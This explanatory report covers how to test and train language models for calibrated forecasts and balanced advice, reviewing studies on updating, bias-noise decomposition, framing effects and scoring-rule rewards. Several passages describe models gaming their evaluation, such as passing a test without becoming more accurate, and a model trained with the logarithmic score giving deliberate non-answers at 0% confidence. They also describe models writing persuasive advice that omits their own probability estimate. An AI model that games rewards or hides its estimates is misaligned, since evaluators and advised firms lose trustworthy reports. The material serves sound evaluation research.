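Odds of 7 to 12 are a probability of 7/19, or about 37%, so the model should come down from 70% by about 33 points. If it stops at 62%, it has come down by 8 points, and its updating ratio, the share of the correct change it made, is 8/33, or about 24%.

Tetlock calculated that when events went against his experts' forecasts, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. Collins adds that in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. *Expert Political Judgment* also gives the figures for forecasts that came true. The table applies all four figures to a forecaster who starts at 70% and sees evidence that favours one side by four to one.

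| | Share of the prescribed change, evidence against | New probability | Share of the prescribed change, evidence in favour | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 64% | 80% | 86% |
| Foxes | 59% | 50% | 60% | 82% |
| Bayes' rule | 100% | 37% | 100% | 90% |

Foxes were too slow to change their minds, but equally slow in both directions. Hedgehogs accepted evidence for their view about four times as readily as evidence against it. The difference between the two ratios is therefore a better measure of one-sided commitment than either ratio alone. A model that moves 24% of the way against its thesis and 25% of the way in favour is slow to update in both directions, and a trainer who classed it as a hedgehog would be trying to correct the wrong problem.

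The calculation requires an estimate of how strong the evidence is. It is better to ask the model for this beforehand, in a separate conversation, and use its answers in the calculation. The evaluator asks how likely such a survey result would be if the thesis were true and if it were false. Stating in the prompt that the result is four times as likely if the thesis is false would make the step mostly a test of arithmetic. However, a model that calls every result equally likely either way never has to change its confidence in the thesis, so some of the cases should use evidence whose strength the evaluator knows from historical records.

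To separate commitment from misreading, the evaluator can also give the original facts and the survey together to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't argued for anything. If the fresh copy estimates 40% and the copy that defended the thesis estimates 62%, the difference comes from having argued for it. If both estimate 62%, the model has given the survey too little weight.

The same conversations can reveal a habit that Tetlock found in both hedgehogs and foxes. Collins writes that the experts almost always calculated odds as if their own view of the world were certainly correct. Suppose the model gives its thesis a 70% chance of being true, and gives the firm a 60% chance of a profit if the thesis is true and 15% if it is false. Its overall forecast should be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%. If it tells the firm 60%, it has left out the 30% chance that its thesis is false.

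The updating ratio is unreliable when the starting probability is near 0% or 100%. The same evidence should bring a forecaster who starts at 99% down only to about 96%, so rounding an answer by one point changes the ratio by a third. Cases that start between about 20% and 80% avoid this problem.

Rewarding big changes of mind would also be a mistake. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 tournament forecasters and found that the accurate ones updated often and in small steps. For an untrained forecaster, their model predicted a Brier score (from 0 to 2, where lower is better) of 0.33 with an average change of 10 percentage points, 0.36 with 20 points and 0.39 with 31 points. Forecasters who made small changes tended to have better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change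 had been 20–30% larger, the final scores improved by only 0.3%. Most news about a forecasting question is weak evidence and deserves a small response, so a trainer wants a ratio near 100%, however small the movement.

A model could get a good ratio by yielding to every objection, so the evaluator should also include evidence that supports the thesis and evidence that has no bearing on it, such as a survey of bicycle ownership in Denmark. A model could also lower its probability of a profit to 37% and still recommend that the firm enter the market. If the firm has said it needs at least an even chance of a profit, the recommendation should change when that probability crosses 50%.

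### Step 4: Score the parts that will resolve

Nothing so far compares the advice with what happens. To do that, the evaluator has to find parts of the open question that will eventually have answers, and ask the model for probabilities. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. For the bicycle firm, the evaluator could ask how likely it is that Chicago will finish its planned bicycle lanes by 31 December, or that a trial in two cities will sell 200 bicycles in six months. A fixed date and a clear threshold also rule out two standard excuses for a failed forecast, that the event nearly happened and that it will happen later.

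The Brier score measures how far off the probabilities were, but doesn't identify the cause. A slanted adviser, an erratic one and an uninformed one can all score badly, and they need different remedies. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a way to tell these faults apart in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They introduce it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in this table, on the scale from 0 to 1, follow from their examples.

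| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed: sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Uninformed: sees nothing | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Slanted: sees nothing, thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |
| Erratic: sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

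The informed and the erratic forecaster give the same mixture of answers, half 0% and half 50%, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the forecasts alone. Only the informed forecaster's answers rise and fall with the outcomes.

To apply this to real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine that everything bearing on an event adds up to a hidden quantity *Z\**, and that the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster has only an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. The three components are then

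$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\qquad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\qquad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

Bias is how far the readings are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of their variation that correlates with the truth, and noise is the rest. The researchers assume that both quantities follow a bell curve and fix the variance of *Z\** at 1, so information runs from 0 to 1. They also assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them. Their software estimates the components for two groups at once, so it suits comparing a model before and after training.

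Noise distorts measurements of slant that compare the average forecast with how often the events happened. In a simulation built to resemble untrained forecasters, Satopää and colleagues had 21% of events occur. With the bias and noise they chose, the average forecast works out at about 41%. Removing all the bias would still leave it at about 28%, because random errors pull forecasts of unlikely events towards the middle. Comparing only the averages would therefore mistake some inconsistency for slant.

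Bias is meaningful only if "yes" means the same kind of outcome on every question. Satopää and colleagues worded their questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so bias meant expecting too much or too little change. Suppose an adviser shifts every forecast 15 points toward the thesis that cities are turning away from the car. The forecast that the bicycle lanes will open is 15 points too high, the forecast that car sales will rise is 15 points too low, and the average error is zero despite the bias. For advice, the evaluator should word each question so that "yes" is what the model's thesis predicts. The questions can then come from hundreds of unrelated cases, and the bias measures how much the model overrates whatever thesis it has adopted.

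Reliable estimates require many questions. In the simulations, estimates based on 10 questions were imprecise, and they improved steadily as the number rose to 200. With 100 questions, the typical error in a component was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05. For comparison, the estimated bias of untrained individuals in the real tournament was 0.46. An evaluator with about 100 resolved questions could therefore detect a bias that large, but a handful of questions about one firm would be useless.

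The tournament results also show why a better Brier score doesn't prove that an adviser is less slanted. The training that Mellers and colleagues tested was partly meant to reduce bias, but people working alone had an estimated bias of 0.46 without it and 0.45 with it. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the training worked mainly by reducing noise.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models, using 965 questions and five answers to each. Two trained versions of one model had almost identical Brier scores but different amounts of information and noise. However, the estimates can depend on whether the method is fitted to single answers or to medians. For another version, the improvement credited to lower bias fell from 4.5% of the untrained model's score with a single answer to 1.9% with the median of the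 five. An evaluator should fit the method both ways and distrust a difference that appears in only one of the fits.

The right remedy depends on which fault a model has. An uninformed model may need a search tool. For an erratic one, asking several times and averaging the answers should help. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does little to correct a slant. Human hedgehogs are a partial exception, since Collins reports that the average of their forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. But Tetlock's hedgehogs held many different theses, so their errors partly cancelled, whereas twenty answers from one model with one favourite thesis would all lean the same way.

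A model could do well on every question that resolves and still give one-sided advice. Anna may be right about the bicycle lanes and the price of parking, but wrong that they will lead people to buy Dutch cargo bicycles. Most advice is also conditional, and the best defence of hedgehogs concerns conditional forecasts. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) summarises Cochrane's argument that hedgehogs excel at these forecasts, such as how a big stimulus would change GDP, which Tetlock's questions did not ask for. An evaluator can include conditional questions ("If the city raises parking charges, will bicycle sales grow by 10%?") and score those whose condition is met. But cities that raise parking charges probably differ from cities that don't, so even a good score would not prove that the model can predict the effect of the charge itself.

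A cautious model could keep its bias and noise low by always giving the historical average, but its forecasts would also contain little information. A model could also look good by choosing easy questions, so the evaluator has to choose the questions. The hardest case to catch is a model that gives careful probabilities when asked for a forecast but argues enthusiastically for one option when asked for advice. The evaluator should ask for a forecast and advice in the same answer, then supply different probabilities for the same events in a new conversation. If the recommendation never changes, the model isn't using its forecasts.

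### Check the test against accuracy

The first three steps are useful only if they predict accuracy better than a model's answer length and general ability do. Atanasov and colleagues show how to check this. They split each person's questions into two halves, used updating habits on one half to predict accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Separate halves prevent a lucky run on a few questions from affecting both the measured habit and the accuracy it is meant to predict.

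They also added rival explanations to the regression. Forecasters who re-entered the same forecast unchanged tended to be less accurate, but this habit no longer made a clear difference once they controlled for intelligence and other psychological measures. The size and frequency of updates still did. When they controlled for past accuracy instead, the coefficient for update size shrank from 0.098 to 0.024, so most of the information in update size was already in the forecaster's track record. That is less of a drawback for open questions, where there may be no track record to consult.

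With language models, the evaluator would run steps 1 to 3 on half of the cases, score forecasts on the other half, and include answer length and results on general ability tests in the regression. The evaluator should drop any step that adds nothing. The main difficulty is the small sample. Atanasov and colleagues had 515 people, whereas an evaluator may have a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Training one base model in twenty or thirty different ways would give more variation in style while keeping general ability roughly constant.

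The evaluator has to repeat the check after training, because a measure that predicts accuracy in models that weren't trained on it may stop doing so once it becomes the reward. Some cases, and ideally a different text scorer, should be kept out of training for this purpose. If training improves a model's results on the first three steps but not its Brier score on the reserved questions, the model has learned to pass the test without becoming more accurate.

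## What tests of current models' advice have found

Researchers have tested current language models for several faults that resemble single-thesis reasoning, such as ignoring obvious doubts about cause and effect, recommending the same strategy to very different companies, and changing their advice when the user words the same odds differently. The results are only indirect evidence of single-thesis reasoning, because the studies don't score models as hedgehogs or foxes and a model can have any of these faults for other reasons.

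### Doubts that appear only on request

The bicycle firm might read that European companies grew faster after they began selling in America. Exporting may have made them grow, or perhaps only companies that were already growing could afford to export. An adviser who recommends exporting for this reason has accepted one explanation and ignored another that fits the evidence equally well.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models raise such doubts. The study used six scenarios about companies and generative AI, each with an academic and a practical prompt. In one scenario, firms that spent more on AI had also cut more staff, with a correlation of 0.61. The academic prompt gave these data and asked whether they showed that AI causes job cuts, while the practical prompt came from a manager who wanted advice. Four models answered each of the twelve prompts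 ten times, for a total of 480 answers, and a language model graded them from 0 to 3. To pass, an answer had to score at least 2, which required naming a specific rival explanation, such as reverse causation.

In a second experiment, Okumura replied to each practical answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column of the table shows how many of the failed answers passed after this prompt.

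| Model | Academic prompts: passed | Practical prompts: passed | Failed practical answers that passed after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

Most of the practical prompts left out the data, so these figures may not show that models drop their caution when people ask for advice. In the job-cuts scenario, a manager asks how to structure an argument to a management meeting that AI is a way to reduce the workforce. The prompt doesn't mention the correlation, so the model can't question it. Okumura explains in an appendix that the omission was deliberate, because the data were background shared by both versions. But each prompt went to the model in a separate session, so the model didn't have the data when it answered the practical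 version.

Only one scenario included the data in both of its prompts. In its practical prompt, a consulting firm's reports took 40% less time to write after it introduced AI, and a manager at another company asks, "How should we judge this?" Three of the models passed all ten times on this prompt, and Gemini passed four of ten. On the other five practical prompts, the four models together passed once in 200 answers, so almost all of the drop comes from prompts without data.

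Okumura's alternative explanation is that the consulting prompt asked an open question, while the other five asked for help with a course of action already chosen. Because the same prompts differed in both the data and the request, the study can't separate the two effects. A better experiment would include the data in every prompt and change only the request.

Some of the practical prompts also give a model little reason to raise doubts about causation. In one, a manager who has been told to adopt AI throughout a department asks how to draw up the plan, and a model that simply writes the plan has answered the question. When the request is for help with a management meeting, though, a good adviser would warn the manager that somebody there may ask for evidence.

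Despite these problems, the follow-up results show that the models can produce the objections but often don't raise them unprompted. A trainer may therefore not need to teach a model what reverse causation is, only when to bring it up. The follow-up does hint at the answer, because it mentions causal relationships and the grader was looking for doubts about causation. Okumura didn't try a neutral request to think again. The grades also record only whether a doubt appears in the text, not whether the recommendation changed.

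The grader was Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models in the test. Okumura alone checked its grading, on 50 of Opus's own practical answers, and agreed with 90% of the grades. Nobody checked the grades it gave the other three models. These weaknesses probably don't explain the results, because the difference between one pass in 200 and 34 in 40 is too large to come from a few wrong grades. The narrow range of cases is a more serious problem. All six scenarios were about AI in business, all the prompts were in Japanese, and ten answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how a model would answer a different one.

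Okumura suggests that models learned this behaviour from training that rewards helpfulness, since people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations. That is plausible, but the experiment compared prompts rather than training methods, so it can't test the idea.

### The same strategy for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, found that language models tend to give different companies the same strategic advice. They presented models with seven common tensions in business strategy. The models mostly favoured differentiation (offering something distinctive) over commoditization (selling a standard product), long-term over short-term strategies, and using technology to help workers over using it to replace them.

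The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The models had to choose between two solutions to each problem. They often still strongly preferred the same solution when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for the pros and cons. *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, notes that more detail about the company helped only a little.

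The result for pros and cons matters most here because many people would request such a list to get more balanced advice. In a short article under the same title, Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular instead of working out what suits the company.

However, giving every company the same answer can be reasonable. Rogelberg reports that the researchers expected varied choices if the models were responding to the details of each case. That holds only if the right choice varies and the prompt contains enough information to identify it. Suppose a long-term strategy is right for 70% of companies, and nothing in the prompt shows which ones. An adviser who always recommends it will be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for one who recommends it to a random 70% of companies. To show that a model ignores context, researchers need cases in which the unfashionable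 option is clearly right, such as a company with only enough cash for six weeks.

Forcing a choice between two options could also exaggerate the effect. A model that leans slightly towards one option and a model that is certain of it will both look completely one-sided if each always picks the option it favours. Rogelberg notes that ChatGPT sometimes rejected the choice and recommended both solutions.

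In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between reasonable pieces of advice that reflected the values of different cultural regions. Every model chose the Nordic option most often, but only 20.2% of the time on average, about twice the rate expected by chance. This preference is clear but much weaker than the almost uniform choices Levina describes, which suggests that results can look very different when there are more options.

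A choice between two options can make a moderate preference look strong. As a rough illustration, if there are ten options and the Nordic one is 2.25 times as attractive as each of the others, a model that chooses in proportion to attractiveness will pick it 20% of the time. With only one alternative, the same model would pick it 69% of the time. But 69% is still far from picking the same option every time, so the preferences in strategy advice are probably stronger than the Nordic one, unless the models always pick their favourite. The two studies also asked about different subjects. The most direct check would be to ask the same strategy questions in three ways: as a choice between two options, as a choice that allows mixed answers, and as a request for the probability that each option would succeed.

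Romasanta and colleagues warn against hybrid strategies that lack focus, and the Duisburg-Essen summary recommends treating such strategies as a warning sign and analysing the risks and benefits of each option separately. This is good advice when the model writes something like "pursue quick wins while building for the long term", which rules nothing out. Ben's trial in two cities also combines two options, entering the market and waiting, but it tells the firm what to do now and what result would justify going further. A test that counted every mixed answer as evasive would penalise Ben for the most useful part of his advice.

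### The same odds in different words

The answers a model is allowed to give also affect how sensitive it appears to wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, covering health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario had two versions, one giving the chance of a good outcome and the other the chance of not getting it. For the bicycle firm, these might be a 40% chance of making a profit and a 60% chance of not making one. Seven models recommended the action, advised against it, or answered "uncertain".

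The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% of cases switched directly between yes and no, and 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Counting only direct reversals would therefore make wording appear to have little effect.

Most of the 2,153 changes were toward a more negative answer when the prompt mentioned the bad outcome. The answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681, which together make up 92% of the changes. People who read a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the prompt they came from also rated those about the bad outcome more directive (3.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.23). Describing the same odds pessimistically therefore seems to make the advice more negative and firmer.

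Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34.3% of the time between the two versions. In the main test, the rate of change varied widely by model, from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies with the conversational prompts. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate for repeated answers to one prompt. Telling the model to base its answer on the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%. Part of the first remedy's success was to be expected, because adding both figures makes the two versions much more alike. The remedy is still easy to apply for a developer whose users supply probabilities. But someone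 asking about an open question is more likely to supply an enthusiastic or gloomy story, and a developer can't as easily add what the story leaves out.

These results show inconsistency rather than commitment to a thesis, since a model committed to one would give the same advice whatever the wording. Consistent advice can still be bad. Most of the scenarios had no right answer, so the study can't show which version led to the better recommendation.

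### How alike are different models' answers?

Asking another model for a second opinion is less useful if models tend to give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied 25 models in detail and collected 50 answers from each to 100 open-ended prompts. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Answers with very similar meanings score close to 1.

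Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers to the prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two versions of the Qwen model produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this last comparison is too easy. Two answers about selling bicycles in America will both mention cities, prices and competitors, even if one recommends entering the market and the other recommends staying out. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers to the same prompt did so two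 to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only some of their similarity.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such metaphors and found a river in 80.5% of the answers, followed by many less common ideas. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, which removes the second cluster and makes the first look even more dominant. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes models look more alike than most topics would.

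Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the hivemind is real. Neither group compared the models with people, and many people might also choose the river. Schaeffer's group found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that at least some of the sameness comes from how people ask.

The dispute is only partly about advice, since creative writing made up 58% of the requests that Jiang and colleagues collected. Repetition is a fault in poems for reasons that don't apply to forecasts. If 35% is the best estimate of the bicycle firm's chances, fifty answers of 35% are better than fifty different numbers. But several models may share a mistake, and readers may then take their agreement as confirmation. Researchers can't tell from similar wording whether this happens. They would have to test the models on questions with known outcomes and see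 whether they tend to get the same ones wrong.

### Changing course after bad results

An adviser may also defend a plan after it has started to fail. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and in the classic experiment people put the most money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model first gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. It then received five years of results for that division and divided another $20 million between the two.

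Unlike people, the model gave the division it had chosen less money after bad results than after good ones, an average of $4.65 million compared with $14.41 million. The figures were similar when a predecessor had made the first choice, at $5.18 million and $14.19 million, so having made the choice itself did not lead the model to favor that division.

In a second experiment by Barkett and colleagues, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. When the results were bad and the vice president wanted to put more money into the same division, the model supported this in none of 500 cases. When the vice president wanted to move the money, the model supported the failing division in 12.6% of cases. On these figures, the model mostly backed changing course.

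The paper describes the figures for this experiment inconsistently, so the zero is more reliable than the rest. Sometimes the figures seem to measure support for the original division, and sometimes support for whatever the vice president proposed. After good results, the figure was 5.6% when the vice president wanted to stay with the division and 85.8% when the vice president wanted to leave it. This could mean that the model argued against the vice president both times, or that it wanted to abandon a division that was doing well, and neither would be good advice.

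Other conditions produced much more escalation. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they backed the failing division in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. These figures may contain an error. The paper gives the same two numbers as the average share of money that went to the consumer products division, and the numbers are inconsistent with the overall average of 48.7% it also reports.

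In the last experiment, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed a division for more than twenty years and held stock options tied to it. The character was also getting divorced and paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the failing division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. It may have been portraying a man with a lot to lose rather than deciding where the money would do the most good. But developers often assign models a role, and a chatbot told to act as the bicycle firm's champion of American expansion might defend the expansion for the same reason.

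*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also found rigid behavior in a bandit task, where a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like someone trying several slot machines. Small accidental differences, such as the order of the options, grew into stable preferences that new evidence barely changed. The models explored too little when they had the most to learn.

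The two results may be compatible. The investment experiment gave the model a clear report that one division was failing, while a bandit player has to learn from many small outcomes and sees only those of the options it tries. A model might respond well to bad news it is given but do little to look for any. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, since the bicycle firm is unlikely to supply evidence against its own plan.

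### Good forecasts and one-sided advice

These findings don't show that current models are bad at estimating probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A negative score in the table means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
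|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. The bots varied greatly in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so using many bots doesn't remove the need to choose good ones.

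The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they had come close. By then the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its forecasting test, ForecastBench.

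Models do less well at work that involves more than a forecast. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

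Relying on a first attempt could easily lead to reasoning from a single thesis, though the two aren't the same. An adviser who stops at the first plausible account of the bicycle market never weighs a second. The models' preference for their own work also matters for evaluators, because a model that grades its own advice may approve of its own faults.

A model can therefore forecast nearly as well as professionals and still give one-sided advice. A forecasting question requires only a probability, while people who request advice often already have a plan they like. A model that would put the bicycle firm's chance of a profit at 35% might still help the sales director write a persuasive case for expansion that never mentions this estimate. The omission would not affect the model's forecasting record, because nobody scored the letter to the board. This is why the proposed test requires a forecast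 and advice together.

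## Training models to state calibrated probabilities

A forecast given with the advice helps the bicycle firm only if the stated probability is accurate. Developers can train a model to state accurate probabilities, but not with the usual reward for questions with checkable answers.

### Why a correctness-only reward leads to confident guessing

Suppose a trainer asks a model when a small Dutch bicycle maker opened its first factory. The model weakly associates the company with 1904, which has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing averages 0.1 and "I don't know" always gets 0, so training on many such questions makes the model guess more often.

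Because this reward ignores the stated confidence, the model never learns to state low confidence when it is guessing, and a model that starts out overconfident can stay that way or get worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of these paragraphs in two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

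After correctness-only training, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. It had not been asked for its confidence during training, so the researchers asked for it after each test answer. Nearly all the stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, and they did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Paying for accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence *q* with every answer, and to subtract the Brier score of that confidence from the correctness reward:

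$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table applies this to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A correctness-only reward would average 0.60 in all three rows. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states probability *q*, the new reward averages *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a given answer, this average is highest when the model states the true probability, which gives *p*². The model can raise it further by finding an answer with a higher *p*. An answer that is right 70% of the time averages 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence.

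That incentive to find better answers depends on the scoring rule. A model can always get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this trick earns 0, which is less than *p*² for any answer with some chance of being right.

The trick can raise the model's reward if the developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The penalty is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or about −0.07, when the model states 60% confidence. Deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence gets 0, so nonsense is the better choice whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right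 answers lowers that threshold but never removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, as long as the reward for being right is large enough.

They also tried the logarithmic score. In a toy task, the model saw a few random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer "−1" with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that non-answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the model was less often uncertain, training with the logarithmic score avoided this failure and reached 59.5% accuracy. Rewarding only calibration, and not correctness, reduced accuracy on HotpotQA to zero even with the Brier score.

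### What the combined reward changed

The next table shows calibration error. Answers are sorted into ten groups by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size. The other tasks were six sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense that were not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
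|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Correctness-only training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model's accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already far too high. Adding each model's calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough average confidence of about 93% before training and 100% after. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence increased the calibration error.

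With two other models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, correctness-only training left the calibration error on other tasks almost unchanged (0.48 before and after for OLMo 2, 0.28 before and 0.29 after for Qwen3). The combined reward lowered the error to 0.20 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Qwen3. The evidence that correctness-only training fails to fix overconfidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes overconfidence worse.

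The combined reward improved the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Lowering every confidence by 20 points could reduce calibration error without improving this ability. On the other tasks, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time after training with the combined reward, compared with 54% for the untrained model and 50% after correctness-only training.

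An error of 0.21 is still large, since the stated confidence was off by about 21 points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences in competing answers tended to add up to more than 100%, much like the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave to detailed scenarios for Canada. Results from a single test set can also be misleading. On one of the six, every model was right about 90% of the time, so the model that was always nearly certain happened to look well calibrated.

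Training with the combined reward improved calibration much more than prompting a model to write about its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its possible mistakes before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09, even when they told it to skip the analysis. Adding "consider how you might be wrong" to a prompt is therefore likely to improve calibration only slightly.

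An alternative to the combined reward is to train a second model of the same size to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers are right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, not much worse than the combined reward's. This approach requires running two models, but it doesn't change the first one.

### Training on real forecasts

The bicycle firm's question is about the future, so no training set contains the answer. Developers can instead use past events whose outcomes they know and hide those outcomes from the model. Turtel and colleagues, including Tetlock and Satopää, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing, all about news events 7 to 90 days ahead. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was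 suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model received news published up to 15 January, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability.

The researchers trained the model separately with each of five proper scoring rules. The spherical score in the table is another bounded rule. The two beta scores are related to the Brier score, but one gives more weight to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 50%. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

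| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. Training with the Brier reward lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training more than doubled the model's advantage over a constant answer. Longer reasoning didn't bring better forecasts, and the model that wrote the most had the worst score of the five.

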